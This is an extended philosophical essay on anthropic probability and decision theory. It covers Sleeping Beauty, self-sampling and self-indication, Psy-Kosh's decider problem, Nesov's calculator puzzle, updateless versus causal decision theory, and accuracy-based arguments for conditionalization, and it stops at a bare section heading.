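*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) describes the example. Experimenters put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and wake her on Monday without telling her what day it is. They have tossed a fair coin. If it landed heads, they never wake her again. If it landed tails, they give her a potion that makes her forget Monday, then wake her on Tuesday, again without telling her the day. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

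One answer is 1/2. Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up, so she learns nothing new about the coin by waking. This follows from the self-sampling assumption. Under it, you give each possible world the probability it would have for an outsider, then treat yourself as a random pick from the observers in that world who belong to your reference class, the group with which you compare yourself. Here the class is all of Beauty's awakenings in the experiment. Tails has a probability of 1/2, which she splits equally between Monday and Tuesday, so she is 3/4 sure that it is Monday.

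The other answer is one third. Under the self-indication assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers you might be, across all possible worlds. Here, those are you at three awakenings: Monday with heads, Monday with tails and Tuesday with tails. The coin is fair, so the three have equal weight, and only one happens if the coin lands heads.

Both answers have some intuitive support. It seems right that Beauty should say a half on waking, and that she should still say a half if someone then tells her it is Monday, because the experimenters could toss the coin on Monday night without changing anything. But if she starts at a half and conditionalizes on its being Monday, her credence in heads rises to 0.5 ÷ 0.75, or 2/3. If she starts at a third, it rises to a half. Repeating the experiment doesn't settle which answer is right. Over a hundred runs, a Beauty who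 always guesses heads is right in about 50 runs, but on only about 50 of her 150 awakenings.

For the calculator, the two assumptions give these credences in Even.

| How you count | Omega runs one copy | Omega runs ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Self-sampling among those who seem to see "even" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Self-sampling among everyone in the experiment | 0.66 | 0.52 |

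The last row differs because its reference class includes the person who really sees "odd". With one copy, only half of the observers in an "odd" world have your experience, so you halve the weights of the copy's two places. If you are a copy, Q is 99 times as likely to be Odd as Even, whichever row you choose. You can therefore command "odd" without deciding between the assumptions, since the choice affects only your opinion about Q.

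The self-indication and self-sampling assumptions both have consequences that many people find hard to accept. In a case of Nick Bostrom's, scientists are choosing between two theories of the universe that fit the evidence equally well, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. If you could be any of those observers, self-indication makes the more populous theory a trillion times as likely, so a philosopher who accepts it can tell the scientists that they don't need an experiment to decide. For self-sampling, suppose someone creates you in a red jacket and will then toss a fair coin, making nobody else if it lands heads and a million people in blue jackets if it lands tails. You can see that your jacket is red. If your reference class is everyone, your odds on heads before the toss should be about a million to one, because if the coin were going to land tails,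 you would very probably have been one of the people in blue.

### Rooms, marbles and deciders

In 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky used a thought experiment about copies to argue that something is wrong with anthropic updating itself. There are twenty copies of you in separate rooms. If a coin lands heads, eighteen of the rooms are green and two are red. If it lands tails, two are green and eighteen are red. (The "coin" is a mathematical fact you don't know, like the parity of Q.) He offers the copies in green rooms a deal in which he gives $1 to every copy in a green room and takes $3 from every copy in a red one. You care equally about all the copies, and you expect them to answer alike.

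The deal looks bad beforehand. It gains 18 − 6, or $12, on heads, but loses 54 − 2, or $52, on tails, so a policy of accepting loses $20 on average. Then you wake up in a green room. Waking in a green room is nine times as likely on heads as on tails, so you are now 90% sure of heads. The deal is now worth 0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52, or $5.60, and you want to accept it.

Psy-Kosh, a commenter, noticed that the case doesn't need copies. Twenty different people drawing marbles from a bucket that is mostly green or mostly red would face the same conflict. In the usual form of Psy-Kosh's problem, ten people want to help a charity. If a fair coin lands heads, the organiser makes one of them, chosen at random, a "decider". If it lands tails, nine of them become deciders. The organiser privately tells each person whether they are a decider. Each decider says "yea" or "nay", and the donation depends on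 the answers.

| | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) |
|---|---|---|
| All deciders say "yea" | $100 | $1,000 |
| All deciders say "nay" | $700 | $700 |
| The deciders disagree | not possible | nothing |

Before the toss, planning to say "yea" is worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $1,000, or $550, and planning to say "nay" is worth $700, so the group should agree on "nay". Then the organiser tells you that you are a decider. Nine people in ten hear this if the coin lands tails and one in ten if it lands heads, so you are now 90% sure of tails. If the deciders will all answer as you do, "yea" now seems to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100, or $910, against $700 for "nay".

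The 90% is correct. If you ran the experiment many times, nine out of ten people who heard that they were deciders would be in a tails run. The update is an ordinary one, like reading a scanner, because nobody has copied you or given you a potion. The problem is very close to the one under Nesov's rule, where 99 people with correct readings all commanded what went on one sheet. Here the nine people who are right about tails share one donation, while the one person who is wrong has a whole donation to herself.

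### Which probability goes into the sum

Several repairs keep the 90% but change how you use it. One divides responsibility among the deciders, so if there are nine, you credit yourself with only a ninth of the donation. "Yea" is then worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100, or $110, and "nay" is worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700, or $140. These are a fifth of the plan's values, $550 and $700, so dividing responsibility always ranks the options as the plan does.

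The reason to divide is less clear. If eight others say "yea" and you say "nay", the charity gets nothing, so each decider on tails could prevent the whole donation. A causal decision theorist's choice depends on what the others will say.

| What any other deciders say | Value of your "yea" | Value of your "nay" |
|---|---|---|
| "yea" | $910 | $70 |
| "nay" | $10 | $700 |

You should say whichever of "yea" and "nay" you expect from the others, so either answer is stable once everyone expects it. The $910 is the correct value of your "yea" if the others say "yea", but moving the group from "nay" to "yea" would require all of you to switch, in every case where any of you might be a decider.

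Another repair comes from Sawin's idea that you should update on your answer being the one that counts. Suppose Yudkowsky picks one of the copies in green rooms at random and does what that copy says. All the copies answer alike, so this doesn't change the outcome. Each has a 1/18 chance of being picked on heads and a 1/2 chance on tails. Seeing green moved your odds on heads to 9 to 1. If you then make the anthropic update of supposing that he picked you, they return to 1 to 1, and the deal is again worth −$20. The same update works in Psy-Kosh's problem, with chances of 1/9 and 1.

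You could also condition on the weaker fact that someone sees green, which leaves heads at one half because someone sees green whichever way the coin lands. A defender of this proposal says that conditioning on "I see green" differs from conditioning on "the decider sees green", even when you are the decider, because you might have seen red but the decider always sees green. Suppose you are also offered a personal bet in which you win $10 for guessing the coin correctly and lose $10 for guessing wrongly. On this proposal, you should use 90% for the personal bet and guess heads, but use 50% for the collective deal and turn it down. This gives the best results in both.

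But you know that *you* see green, which entails that someone does, and you should normally condition on the strongest thing you know. A critic thought the proposal relied on whichever reading of the evidence avoided the awkward result, and tested it with a case in which you learn that everyone else who sees green has already said yes. The defender replied that you are then the only one deciding, so you should go back to 90% and accept. Accepting is right, as it is in the first row of the table of what the others say. But your evidence about the coin hasn't changed, so the reason for using a different number must be what your answer will affect.

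The critic prefers perspective-based reasoning, which takes the first-person point of view as basic and doesn't mix it with any other. From your own perspective, the probability is 90%, and you use it for decisions you make for your own payoff. A plan made beforehand for everyone is coordination rather than a decision of your own. You assess it from outside, where there is no "I" who has seen anything, so you use 50%. The paradox comes from starting with the plan and switching to the first person halfway through.

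This fits Psy-Kosh's problem well, because there is a group with a plan. Nesov's calculator is hard to classify. Only one person ever takes the test, and nobody has agreed on anything, which suggests that the command is her own decision and that she should use 99%. But the command takes effect only where she saw something else, and in that respect it is more like a rule for a team. The proposal needs a further principle to classify the case, and the obvious one is to look at where the command takes effect, which was Sawin's starting point.

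### Counting the evidence twice

Evidential decision theory has a different problem. One LessWrong writer who finds the theory compelling reported being confused by a bet involving a 99% reliable calculator. You initially give a mathematical statement X a probability of one half, and the calculator then shows that X is true. Someone offers you a bet that pays $1 if X is true and loses you $1,000 if it is false. You should refuse, because the expected value is 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01.

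Now suppose that the universe is very large, that N copies of you face this bet, and that you care about their total winnings. The calculator makes its errors at random, so if X is true, 0.99N of the copies have seen "true", and if X is false, 0.01N have. They all decide as you do. You update on the reading, become 99% sure of X, and work out the total if you accept:

0.99 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01N × $1,000 = $0.88N

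So you accept, although a policy of accepting is worth 0.5 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.5 × 0.01N × $1,000, a loss of about $4.50 per copy. You would even risk $9,801 to win $1. That figure is 99 squared because you have used the reading twice, once to form your belief about X and again to count the copies who share your observation.

You have to give up either the update or the counting of copies. A reader of the argument defended using both, because the number of copies who bet with you is a real effect of your decision that the update leaves out. The writer agreed that the counting has to stay, since anyone who cares about all the copies and expects them to act alike has to add up their winnings, but held that the update should go. On this view, updating describes a pattern inside the expected utility calculation, where worlds with more copies who saw "true" contribute more to the sum, rather than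 a step before it. An evidential decision theorist who cares about all her copies would then always choose by the prior.

The tie that some readers found in Nesov's puzzle comes from the same double use. In the bet, both uses favour X, so the odds are squared, while in the puzzle the two uses cancel.

Whether you count twice depends on the combination of your decision theory and your anthropic assumption. The next table gives the longest odds at which you would bet on X after seeing "true". A causal decision theorist considers only her own bet, while an evidential decision theorist considers the bets of all the copies who decide with her. Self-sampling here uses the copies who saw "true" as its reference class. Some copies see "true" whether X is true or false, so self-sampling leaves the probability of X at one half.

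| | Causal | Evidential |
|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | 99 to 1 | 9,801 to 1 |
| Self-sampling | 1 to 1 | 99 to 1 |

Two of the four combinations of decision theory and anthropic assumption use the reading once and give the sensible answer. One uses it twice, and the causal theorist who self-samples in this way doesn't use it at all. Armstrong points out that an evidential decision theorist with self-sampling generally makes the same decisions as a causal one with self-indication. So you can't infer someone's anthropic probabilities from her bets without knowing her decision theory.

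### Deciding without anthropic probabilities

Armstrong concludes that probability is the wrong tool for these cases. The usual arguments for having credences rest on long-run frequencies or on bets that would lose you money, and he thinks neither settles whether to use self-sampling or self-indication. His anthropic decision theory uses only the probability each world has for an outsider, the agents' preferences, and the fact that identical agents decide alike, all of which both sides accept. One of his principles is that an agent can commit herself to a future decision, unless her later self has forgotten the commitment or wants something different. Another is that if two problems offer identical agents the same choices, with the same consequences and probabilities, the agents should decide the same way in both, however the problems came about.

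The right bet then depends on how much the copies care about each other. In one version of Sleeping Beauty, a machine creates one person on heads and two identical people on tails, and offers each person a ticket that pays $1 on tails, at a price of x. If she wants to maximize everyone's total winnings, buying is worth 0.5 × 2(1 − x) − 0.5x, and she should pay up to about 67 cents. If she wants to maximize the average per person, buying is worth 0.5(1 − x) − 0.5x, and she should pay up to 50 cents. Two people with the same beliefs about the world can therefore bet differently because they want different things, even though their bets look like those of someone who gives tails a probability of 2/3 and someone who gives it 1/2.

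For agents who aren't identical, Armstrong introduces self-confirming linkings, which are beliefs about how your decision relates to other people's that come true if everyone holds them. In Psy-Kosh's problem, the ten people might all believe that the deciders will answer alike. Since they also all want the largest donation, they can compare $550 with $700 and say "nay" without settling how likely tails is. Armstrong presents the theory as the anthropic version of updateless decision theory. He claims only that people who follow it can secure certain gains, not that it is the ideal theory of choice.

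Identical copies can also start to want different things once they know who they are. Suppose you are split into A and B, and each has a button. A's button takes $1 from A and gives B $2, and B's button does nothing. While neither knows which one she is, both want to press. Once A learns that she is A, she will press only if she still cares about B. Omega's copy of you might be in the same position. If she found out that she was a copy, she would command "odd" only if she cared about the mark given to someone outside her simulation.

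### Best overall and best from where you stand

In 2016 Jessica Taylor linked the two approaches by proving that, for agents who keep no memories from one decision to the next, every policy that updateless decision theory would choose is also one that a causal decision theorist with self-indication can accept. That is, if she expects to follow the policy everywhere else, she can't do better by departing from it in the one decision she is making now.

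Psy-Kosh's problem shows how this works. Let each decider say "yea" with probability p, independently of the others. The expected donation is then:

0.5 × [100p + 700(1 − p)] + 0.5 × [1,000p⁹ + 700(1 − p)⁹]

At p = 0, everyone says "nay" and the donation is $700. As p rises from zero, the expected donation initially falls at a rate of $3,450 per unit of p. For a single decider who is 90% sure of tails and expects "nay" from the others, switching to "yea" lowers the expected donation by $690, from $700 to $10 in the earlier table. The rate is exactly five times that loss because a small change in policy applies to every decider, each contributes the effect of her own change, and there are five deciders on average. Self-indication gives each decider the probabilities that make her own expected loss, multiplied by five, equal the rate.

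So a single decider never gains by departing from the policy that is best overall, but this can also be true of a worse policy. At p = 1, the donation is at a lower local maximum of $550. Lowering p reduces it at a rate of $4,200, five times the $840 that a lone decider would lose by switching to "nay", so saying "yea" is acceptable too. Likewise, when Taylor applied her framework to Yudkowsky's rooms, she found that accepting the deal and refusing it were both stable.

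In the calculator problem, if you command "even" with probability c, the expected number of correct sheets is 0.495 + 0.005c + 0.495(1 − c). This falls linearly as c rises, so its only local maximum is at c = 0. A causal decision theorist who thinks she might be Omega's copy can therefore accept only "odd".

### When nobody runs a copy

All this assumes that the predictor makes a copy of you, but Nesov didn't say that it does. Omega might instead make its prediction by proving a theorem about you or recognising your type. Cooper and colleagues ask whether a causal decision theorist can always find reasonable beliefs about where she is that make the best plan acceptable to her.

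In their framework, the agent has a policy, which gives the probability of each action. Some parts of the world, called dependants, behave in ways that depend on it, as a predictor or a like-minded twin does. A dependence function turns the agent's policy into the dependant's. If it returns the policy unchanged, the dependant behaves as an exact copy. The value of a policy beforehand is its expected utility once every dependant has responded to it, whether or not the agent causes the response. Where all dependants are exact copies, the agent divides her credence by what they call generalised thirding, which is self-indication in this setting:

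P(s) = expected number of times s occurs ÷ expected number of times all such states occur

Here s is a state in which she or a copy chooses. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1997 that with these credences, every policy that is best beforehand is acceptable to a causal decision theorist.

To extend this to other dependants, Cooper and colleagues first look for an equivalent story with copies. Suppose a predictor in Newcomb's problem is right only 75% of the time. She could be tossing a coin, then simulating you on tails and filling the box at random on heads. Generalised thirding gives you a 1/3 chance of being in the simulation, so taking one box is better by $1,000,000/3 − $2,000/3, or about $332,667. Multiplying that by 1.5, the average number of agents in the story, gives $499,000, which is how much better the one-box policy is when evaluated beforehand.

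A story like this is available only if the dependence function is a polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients, because running some number of simulations and reacting to what they do produces a function of that form. For other dependence functions, they propose "generalised generalised thirding". It multiplies the weight of each dependant by a number that reflects how strongly that dependant responds to small changes in your policy, and adds a rule for translating your act into what the dependant does. Their main theorem says that if the dependence function is differentiable, a causal decision theorist with these beliefs can accept a policy exactly when no small shift towards any action would raise the policy's value as judged beforehand, a condition the best policy always meets.

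Worse policies can also pass. In one example, Dorothea is deciding whether to testify against her twin Theodora, whose choices loosely follow her own. The best policy is to cooperate about 88% of the time. Never cooperating also passes, and so does cooperating about 36% of the time, which is the worst policy of all. It passes because the value curve is flat at its minimum as well as at its maximum.

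The theorem also needs conditions that can fail, such as dependants responding smoothly. Cooper and colleagues prove that for some problems with sudden jumps, no reasonable beliefs work. They call beliefs reasonable if you give some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, treat your act as making that copy more likely to act the same way, and give no credence to being in a state that can't occur.

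Agents and their copies must also be able to randomise independently. Suppose you can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither. A predictor simulates you and puts $3 in the box the simulation doesn't take, or in a random box if it takes neither. If you and the simulation toss separate coins to choose a box, you gain 50 cents on average. If you and the simulation always make the same choice, any box you take is empty, and the best plan is to take neither. But if you expect the simulation to take neither, then as the real agent you have an even chance of finding $3 in whichever box you take, so paying $1 looks worthwhile, and you can't accept the best plan if you give any credence to being the real agent.

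Neither condition is a problem in the calculator case, because Omega's prediction changes with your policy and you have no reason to randomise. It is harder to say what you should believe. If Omega runs no copy of you, no one else has your experience, and the usual theories of self-location would make you certain that you are the person at the desk. Cooper and colleagues suggest that you might still identify with the prediction, partly because identification should perhaps depend only on how something behaves, and the prediction will match your act. They deliberately let you identify with places where the observations differ from yours. Otherwise, a prisoner and her twin who wore different-coloured shoes could no longer think they might be each other, and the best plan would become unacceptable again.

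The beliefs are therefore very loosely constrained. Any problem has infinitely many permissible sets of weights, and they all lead to the same acceptable policies. When you see "even" and Omega asks for a command, your credence in Even can be anything between 0.01 and 0.99, depending on the weights, but you always command "odd". You should also always accept odds of up to 99 to 1 on Even in a side bet on Q, because the bet pays out only if you are the person at the desk. With a real copy, there is at least a fact about which of two agents you are, and 50% can be your honest opinion about Q. Without one, your credence in Even can vary across almost the whole scale without changing anything you do.

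## The view that belief and action answer different questions

On the conciliatory view, you can keep your credence in Even at 0.99 and tell Omega to write "odd" without contradicting yourself, much as you can insure your house while believing that it won't burn down. On this view, you judge a credence by how well it fits the facts in the branch where you hold it, but a command is part of a plan, so you judge it by what it does in every branch it reaches.

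### Judging acts and judging policies

MacAskill drew a related distinction in his critique of functional decision theory. He wrote that a causal decision theorist can call defecting the right act in a prisoner's dilemma and still hold that the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. Abram Demski quotes this passage in *Coherent Care*, an essay that opposes such reconciliations. Demski has talked to the decision theorist Daniel Herrmann and understands him to hold a view similar to MacAskill's, that updateless theories are about the best policy, while causal and evidential theories are about the best action.

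Cole Wyeth divides the subject further in *What Makes a Theory of Intelligence Useful*. Action theory is about choosing the best action. Policy theory is about choosing the best policy when the environment may read your policy directly, as Omega does. Agent theory is about the best way to build an agent physically, given the limits on its computing power. According to Demski, Wyeth thinks these should be separate fields.

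MacAskill, Herrmann and Wyeth separate acts from policies, which is different from separating belief from action. You can hold a belief and also follow a command, but a policy itself prescribes an act. If refusing is the best act in *Counterfactual Mugging* and paying belongs to the best policy, you still have to keep the $100 or hand it over, and knowing that the two verdicts answer different questions doesn't help you choose.

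The calculator case is easier for them because your command changes nothing in your own branch. You can follow the best policy and say "odd" without choosing an act you consider worse. The difficulty returns only if you want the other sheet to be right and judge your command by the posterior alone.

### Scoring beliefs for accuracy

The conciliatory view also needs a reason for having credence 0.99 in Even, preferably one that doesn't undermine the case for "odd". Greaves and Wallace offer one in *Justifying conditionalisation* (2006). They assign credences a utility that depends on both the credences and how the world is, and prove that under certain conditions conditionalizing is the only updating rule that maximizes the expected value of this utility.

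You can check this for the coin and the scanner with a squared-error score. If your credence in heads is x, the penalty is (1 − x)² if the coin landed heads and x² if it landed tails. Before you use the scanner, you plan to have credence x in heads if it shows "heads" and y if it shows "tails". The four joint cases give the plan an expected penalty of:

0.495(1 − x)² + 0.005x² + 0.005(1 − y)² + 0.495y²

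No term contains both x and y, so you can choose each separately. The part with x is smallest when 0.495(1 − x) = 0.005x, which gives x = 0.99. The part with y is smallest when y = 0.01.

| Credence in heads after "heads" | Credence in heads after "tails" | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9703 |

Judged by the prior, the best plan is therefore to give each reading a credence of 0.99. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) gives the general proof. Each credence is penalized only in the branch where you hold it, so the best plan combines the best credence for each branch.

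The best plan depends on the penalty. If you used the plain distance from the truth, the expected penalty after "heads" would be 0.99(1 − x) + 0.01x, or 0.99 − 0.98x, and the best plan would be to become certain. Squared error avoids this because it is a proper score, meaning that you expect whatever credence you have to do better than any other. Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, argue that the nearly universal requirement that scores be proper can't be true within epistemic decision theory as they think we should understand it. If they are right, the accuracy argument loses a premise, but the argument from sure losses that Rescorla reports doesn't depend on that premise.

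The calculation uses the prior to evaluate a plan for your credences, just as the prior is used to evaluate a plan for your commands. So the same standard gives both the credence of 0.99 and the command "odd". But someone who rejects that standard after seeing the reading could also ask why she should keep the planned credence.

*Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023) defends an argument its writer first made with Hannes Leitgeb, in which you keep your prior weights but add up accuracy only over the worlds that your evidence leaves open. After "heads", you minimise 0.495(1 − x)² + 0.005x², which again gives x = 0.99. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* states Greaves and Wallace's result in a similar form, with the expectation taken in the presence of the evidence. You can therefore defend 0.99 from both before and after the reading.

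If you apply the same restriction to the command, you exclude every world the command affects, so both commands score zero. Your credence is 0.99 whether you judge from before the reading or after it, but you prefer the command "odd" if you judge from before and have no preference if you judge from after. This is why the conciliatory view fits Nesov's puzzle so well.

### When beliefs have effects

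The accuracy calculation assumes that your credence doesn't change the thing it is about. Isaacs and Russell (2022), in *Updating Without Evidence*, mention an odd example in which it does. You might give 2 + 2 = 5 some positive credence, at a small loss of accuracy, if this made you more accurate about whether anyone gives it positive credence. They set such cases aside and refer to later work by Greaves.

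In one of Greaves's cases, Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of them will come out to play with probability 1 − x/2. If she believes what she sees, each has an even chance of coming out, so the best she can do is give each a credence of one half, for a total penalty of 10 × 0.25, or 2.5. If she becomes certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out, and she can be certain of that too. Her only penalty is then 1, for being wrong about the child she can see.

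Hardly anyone thinks this makes the denial rational. One response is that you should believe what your evidence supports, whatever the consequences. This separates belief from action more sharply, but it means that good consequences for accuracy can't be the basic reason for conditionalizing. If you accept the trade instead, you are choosing beliefs by their results, as you would choose acts, so you no longer keep the two separate.

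The problem also arises in Nesov's puzzle if Omega reads your belief instead of asking for a command. Suppose it writes on the other sheet whichever answer you would think more probable on seeing "even". If you believe Even at 0.99, you score 0.5 across the two branches together. If you could somehow push your credence below one half while still writing "even" on your own sheet, you would score 0.99. Someone who holds the conciliatory view can still say that you should believe Even at 0.99, but must admit that this belief lowers your score and that you have no separate command to make up for it.

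### Plans that misfire

Greaves and Wallace's argument also depends on the assumption that you carry out the plan you adopt. Isaacs and Russell drop this assumption. In one of their examples, you are waiting in a cafe for an old friend. The next person to come in is equally likely to be your friend or a stranger who looks similar. You always recognise your friend, but when a stranger comes in, half the time you mistake them for your friend and can't tell that you have.

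You will end up with the credence you planned for your friend whenever your friend comes in, which has probability 1/2, and also when you mistake a stranger for your friend, which happens in half of the cases with a stranger and so has probability 1/4. The best credence to plan for your friend is therefore not certainty but 1/2 ÷ 3/4, or 2/3, that it is your friend. You will end up with the credence you planned for a stranger only when the person is a stranger, so for that case you should plan to be certain that it is a stranger instead of staying at one half.

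The same thing can happen with a display. Suppose you always read "even" correctly, but one time in ten you misread "odd" as "even". You then also use your planned credence for "even" in a tenth of the "odd" branch. In the cases where you use it, Even has a weight of 0.495 + 0.0005 and Odd has 0.005 + 0.0495, so the best credence in Even to plan for is about 0.90. You can treat this as an ordinary posterior, given that you *took* the display to show "even". Isaacs and Russell would resist that description, because in their models you needn't have an opinion about the "guess" that links the world to your credence.

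Another of their examples departs further from conditionalizing. Your brother has a 90% chance of getting into music school if he wins a competition, but you are so involved in his career that the only credences you can hold about it are 0, 0.5 and 1. When he wins, certainty that he will get in has the lower expected penalty under squared error, 0.1 against 0.25 for a credence of 0.5. Under a logarithmic penalty, 0.5 is better, because certainty in a falsehood carries an infinite penalty.

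Schwarz, in *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence*, is sympathetic but wants to separate two kinds of norm. If someone can't adopt the credence her evidence supports, he thinks we can ask which of the credences open to her is best, but we should add that they are all wrong. He doesn't extend this criticism to people with imperfect sensors, who needn't be irrational. The distinction helps the conciliatory view because it lets us say what someone should ideally believe even when the most useful plan for her is to believe something else.

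Schwarz also notices that Isaacs and Russell weigh good and bad cases by their prior probability, even when the actual case is a good one. An epistemologist influenced by Timothy Williamson might disagree. On that view, if your friend walks in and you recognise her, you know who she is and may be sure of it, even though the same disposition would mislead you if a stranger came in. This disagreement is close to the dispute about Omega, since both are about how much a bad result in a situation that didn't happen should count against what you do in the one that did.

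### Two roads to Shangri-La

That dispute is easiest to see in an example where the best plan for your beliefs depends on when you choose it. In Schwarz's *Shangri La Variations*, you toss a coin to decide whether to reach Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. When you walk through the gate, your beliefs about your route stop depending on what you believed before, and your new evidence is the same whichever way you came. You can choose in advance what you will believe once you are inside, but it has to be the same for both routes.

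Let x be your later credence that you came by the mountains. If you choose x before the toss, the expected squared error is 0.5(1 − x)² + 0.5x², which is smallest at one half. If you choose it when you are already on the mountain path, you should plan to stay certain that you came by the mountains, which gives a penalty of zero. The same plan would have left you certain of a falsehood if you had come by sea, but you know that you didn't. Schwarz accepts both answers. You will regret the earlier plan as soon as the coin has landed, but he thinks that's fine because decisions that are rational given some information are often irrational given more.

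Schwarz then imagines engineers designing a robot for the journey. Which design would give the robot the most accurate beliefs depends on the toss, which they can't foresee. If they want the robot to be *rational*, though, Schwarz suggests judging the design by an "ur-prior", the credences of someone with no contingent information, and this leads them to build a robot that ends up unsure. So the traveller on the mountain path should plan to update irrationally, because she has information that the ur-prior leaves out.

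A small change to Nesov's puzzle produces the same conflict for your belief that the original produces for your command. Suppose Omega replaces the credence of your counterpart, who sees "odd", with the credence x that you would have on seeing "even". Your credence is then penalized in both branches. The total expected penalty is 0.5(1 − x)² + 0.5x², so the best credence to plan on beforehand is 0.5. After you have seen "even", 0.99 is still best if you care only about accuracy in your own branch.

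In Nesov's puzzle, the best belief and the best command differ because your belief counts in one branch and your command in another. If a belief counts in a branch other than your own, you have to decide whether to judge it from before or after the reading, just as you do with an act. This suggests that the distinction between belief and action doesn't quite explain why the two verdicts are compatible.

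### Demski's case against separate questions

In *Coherent Care*, Demski accepts that you can ask about acts and policies separately, but denies that this settles the dispute between updateful and updateless theories. He starts with a version of the transparent-box Newcomb problem in which Omega fills the large box only if you would leave the small one behind after seeing that the large one is full. You look, and both boxes are full.

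When both boxes are full, causal and evidential decision theory recommend taking both, while updateless and functional decision theory recommend leaving the small one. (If the large box is empty, you may as well take the small one, since Omega considered only what you would do on seeing a full one.) A person who would take both boxes never sees two full ones, because she makes that choice only in Omega's reasoning about her.

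Demski thinks MacAskill and the others overlook this because they evaluate what he calls decision-points. A decision-point consists of an agent's beliefs and values at a moment, plus the actions open to her. This is what you need to know to give somebody advice. A decision problem, in his sense, takes a complete procedure for making decisions and returns a world, possibly with some randomness, and how good that world is. It can run the procedure at several decision-points, including ones that Omega only imagines. You can then see how well a procedure does and whether an agent who uses it could ever be in the situation described.

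His example of a situation that fails this test is the Smoking Lesion, in which a genetic lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Causal decision theory tells you to smoke if you enjoy it. But if you know that you follow this theory, you can't believe both that smokers are more likely to have the lesion and that this statistic applies to you, since you would smoke with or without the lesion. The story looks fine as a decision-point because the beliefs in it are coherent, and the problem appears only when you try to explain how a causal decision theorist came to have them.

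Demski calls a problem calibrated if an agent's beliefs in it match what really happens, and he defines this in two ways. Under observation calibration, the agent's probabilities after an observation must equal the true probabilities given that observation, but only for observations that occur. Under subjective-state calibration, her probabilities in a given state of mind must be accurate across all the occasions when she is in it, including those when Omega is imagining her. Omega may then imagine only agents who know they might be imaginary.

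These definitions give different beliefs in Nesov's puzzle. By observation calibration, your credence in Even on seeing "even" should be 0.99. By subjective-state calibration, you also have to count the "odd" worlds where Omega imagines you seeing "even". If it imagines you once in each, your credence should be 0.5, and you are back with the anthropic correction. (Demski dislikes having to build an opinion about anthropics into this definition.)

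He leans towards observation calibration because it seems to cover more problems, though he could imagine deciding that the two are equally general. He argues that if you accept observation calibration and also judge procedures by their average performance, updateless decision theory is best, so you should leave the small box and pay in the mugging.

This is hardly an objection for someone who believes Even at 0.99 and commands "odd", because observation calibration requires her credence and her command does better on average. Demski is arguing against people who also want to call taking both boxes, or refusing to pay, the right act. They can answer that they never accepted average performance as the standard for someone who already knows which situation she is in.

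They can also borrow a reply from David Lewis, whom Demski quotes. Lewis granted that a fully rational agent who knows herself might never face a Newcomb problem, but asked whether we might still want to know what a partly rational agent should choose. Demski reads this as a question about giving advice, and points out that designers don't put flaws into an agent on purpose. But a person taking a test didn't design herself, and she needs advice.

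### Choices that work against each other

Demski's other argument doesn't depend on taking the designer's side. He thinks of an agent as a collection of decisions that share a purpose, as an animal's teeth suit its food. Good advice shouldn't set those decisions against each other. By one definition, they conflict if some change in the agent's choices would be better by the preferences held at one decision-point and no worse by those held at any other. Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement.

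The clearest conflict of this kind is in prase's variant of the puzzle, where each self commands what goes on the other's sheet. If each commands its own reading, they spoil each other's answers. Both would prefer to command the opposite, even if each cared only about its own marks.

In Nesov's own version, only the person who sees "even" gives a command. Changing the command from "even" to "odd" doesn't affect her mark, and it gives the person who sees "odd" the answer she believes. If each of them cares only about her own sheet, the change is a Pareto improvement too. But if the person who sees "even" wants both sheets to be right, and judges the other sheet by her own posterior, she will see the change as a loss. The test then doesn't settle which command to give, although Demski says he might define conflict in other ways.

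It doesn't settle the mugging either, since paying helps the self who would see heads at the expense of the one who sees tails. In a proposal he calls incomplete, Demski suggests that an agent can be uncertain about what she should care about, and can treat the coin's outcome as part of that uncertainty. She may then refuse to pay because she wants good results in the real world rather than some other one. This allows some updateful choices, as long as the agent's decisions still share a purpose. A person who likewise uses the calculator's reading to decide which sheet to care about would be indifferent about the command and would have no reason to insist on "even".

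### The missing prior

Evidential decision theory needs only what is in a decision-point, and causal decision theory needs that plus some information about causes. Demski concedes that an updateless agent also needs a prior, which she has to supply herself because the decision problem doesn't provide one.

Knowing that someone is 99% sure Q is even is enough to advise her about her own sheet, but not about Omega's. Suppose Ann began with a credence of 0.5 in Even and used a calculator that is right 99% of the time, while Ben began with a credence of 0.99 and used one that is right half the time, so he learned nothing from it. Both saw "even", are now 99% sure that Q is even, and should write "even" on their own sheets. For Omega's sheet, Ann's weights are 0.005 for "even" and 0.495 for "odd", and Ben's are the reverse.

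Someone who holds that belief and action answer different questions can cite this in support, because advice about acts remains available when nobody can say what the right prior is. Demski sees little drawback for agents that already have a prior, as they do in many Bayesian theories, and suggests that others could carry the prior along with the posterior. But he considers it an open question what a real agent's prior is, and in particular which mathematical truths it should already contain. A prior that contained enough arithmetic would settle the parity of Q before anyone used the calculator.

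## Whether proof carries over where observation does not

You can only find out how a coin in a box landed by looking, but you can work out a formula yourself. Nesov could therefore ask whether logical knowledge, which you get from a proof, would be a better guide to what Omega should write in another branch than observational knowledge, which you get from a display.

There is some reason to expect a proof to carry over to the other branch. A calculator's display can differ between branches, but a valid proof that Q is Even remains valid whatever a calculator shows. It therefore seems to apply to the other test sheet as much as to your own.

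### A proof against a bad calculator

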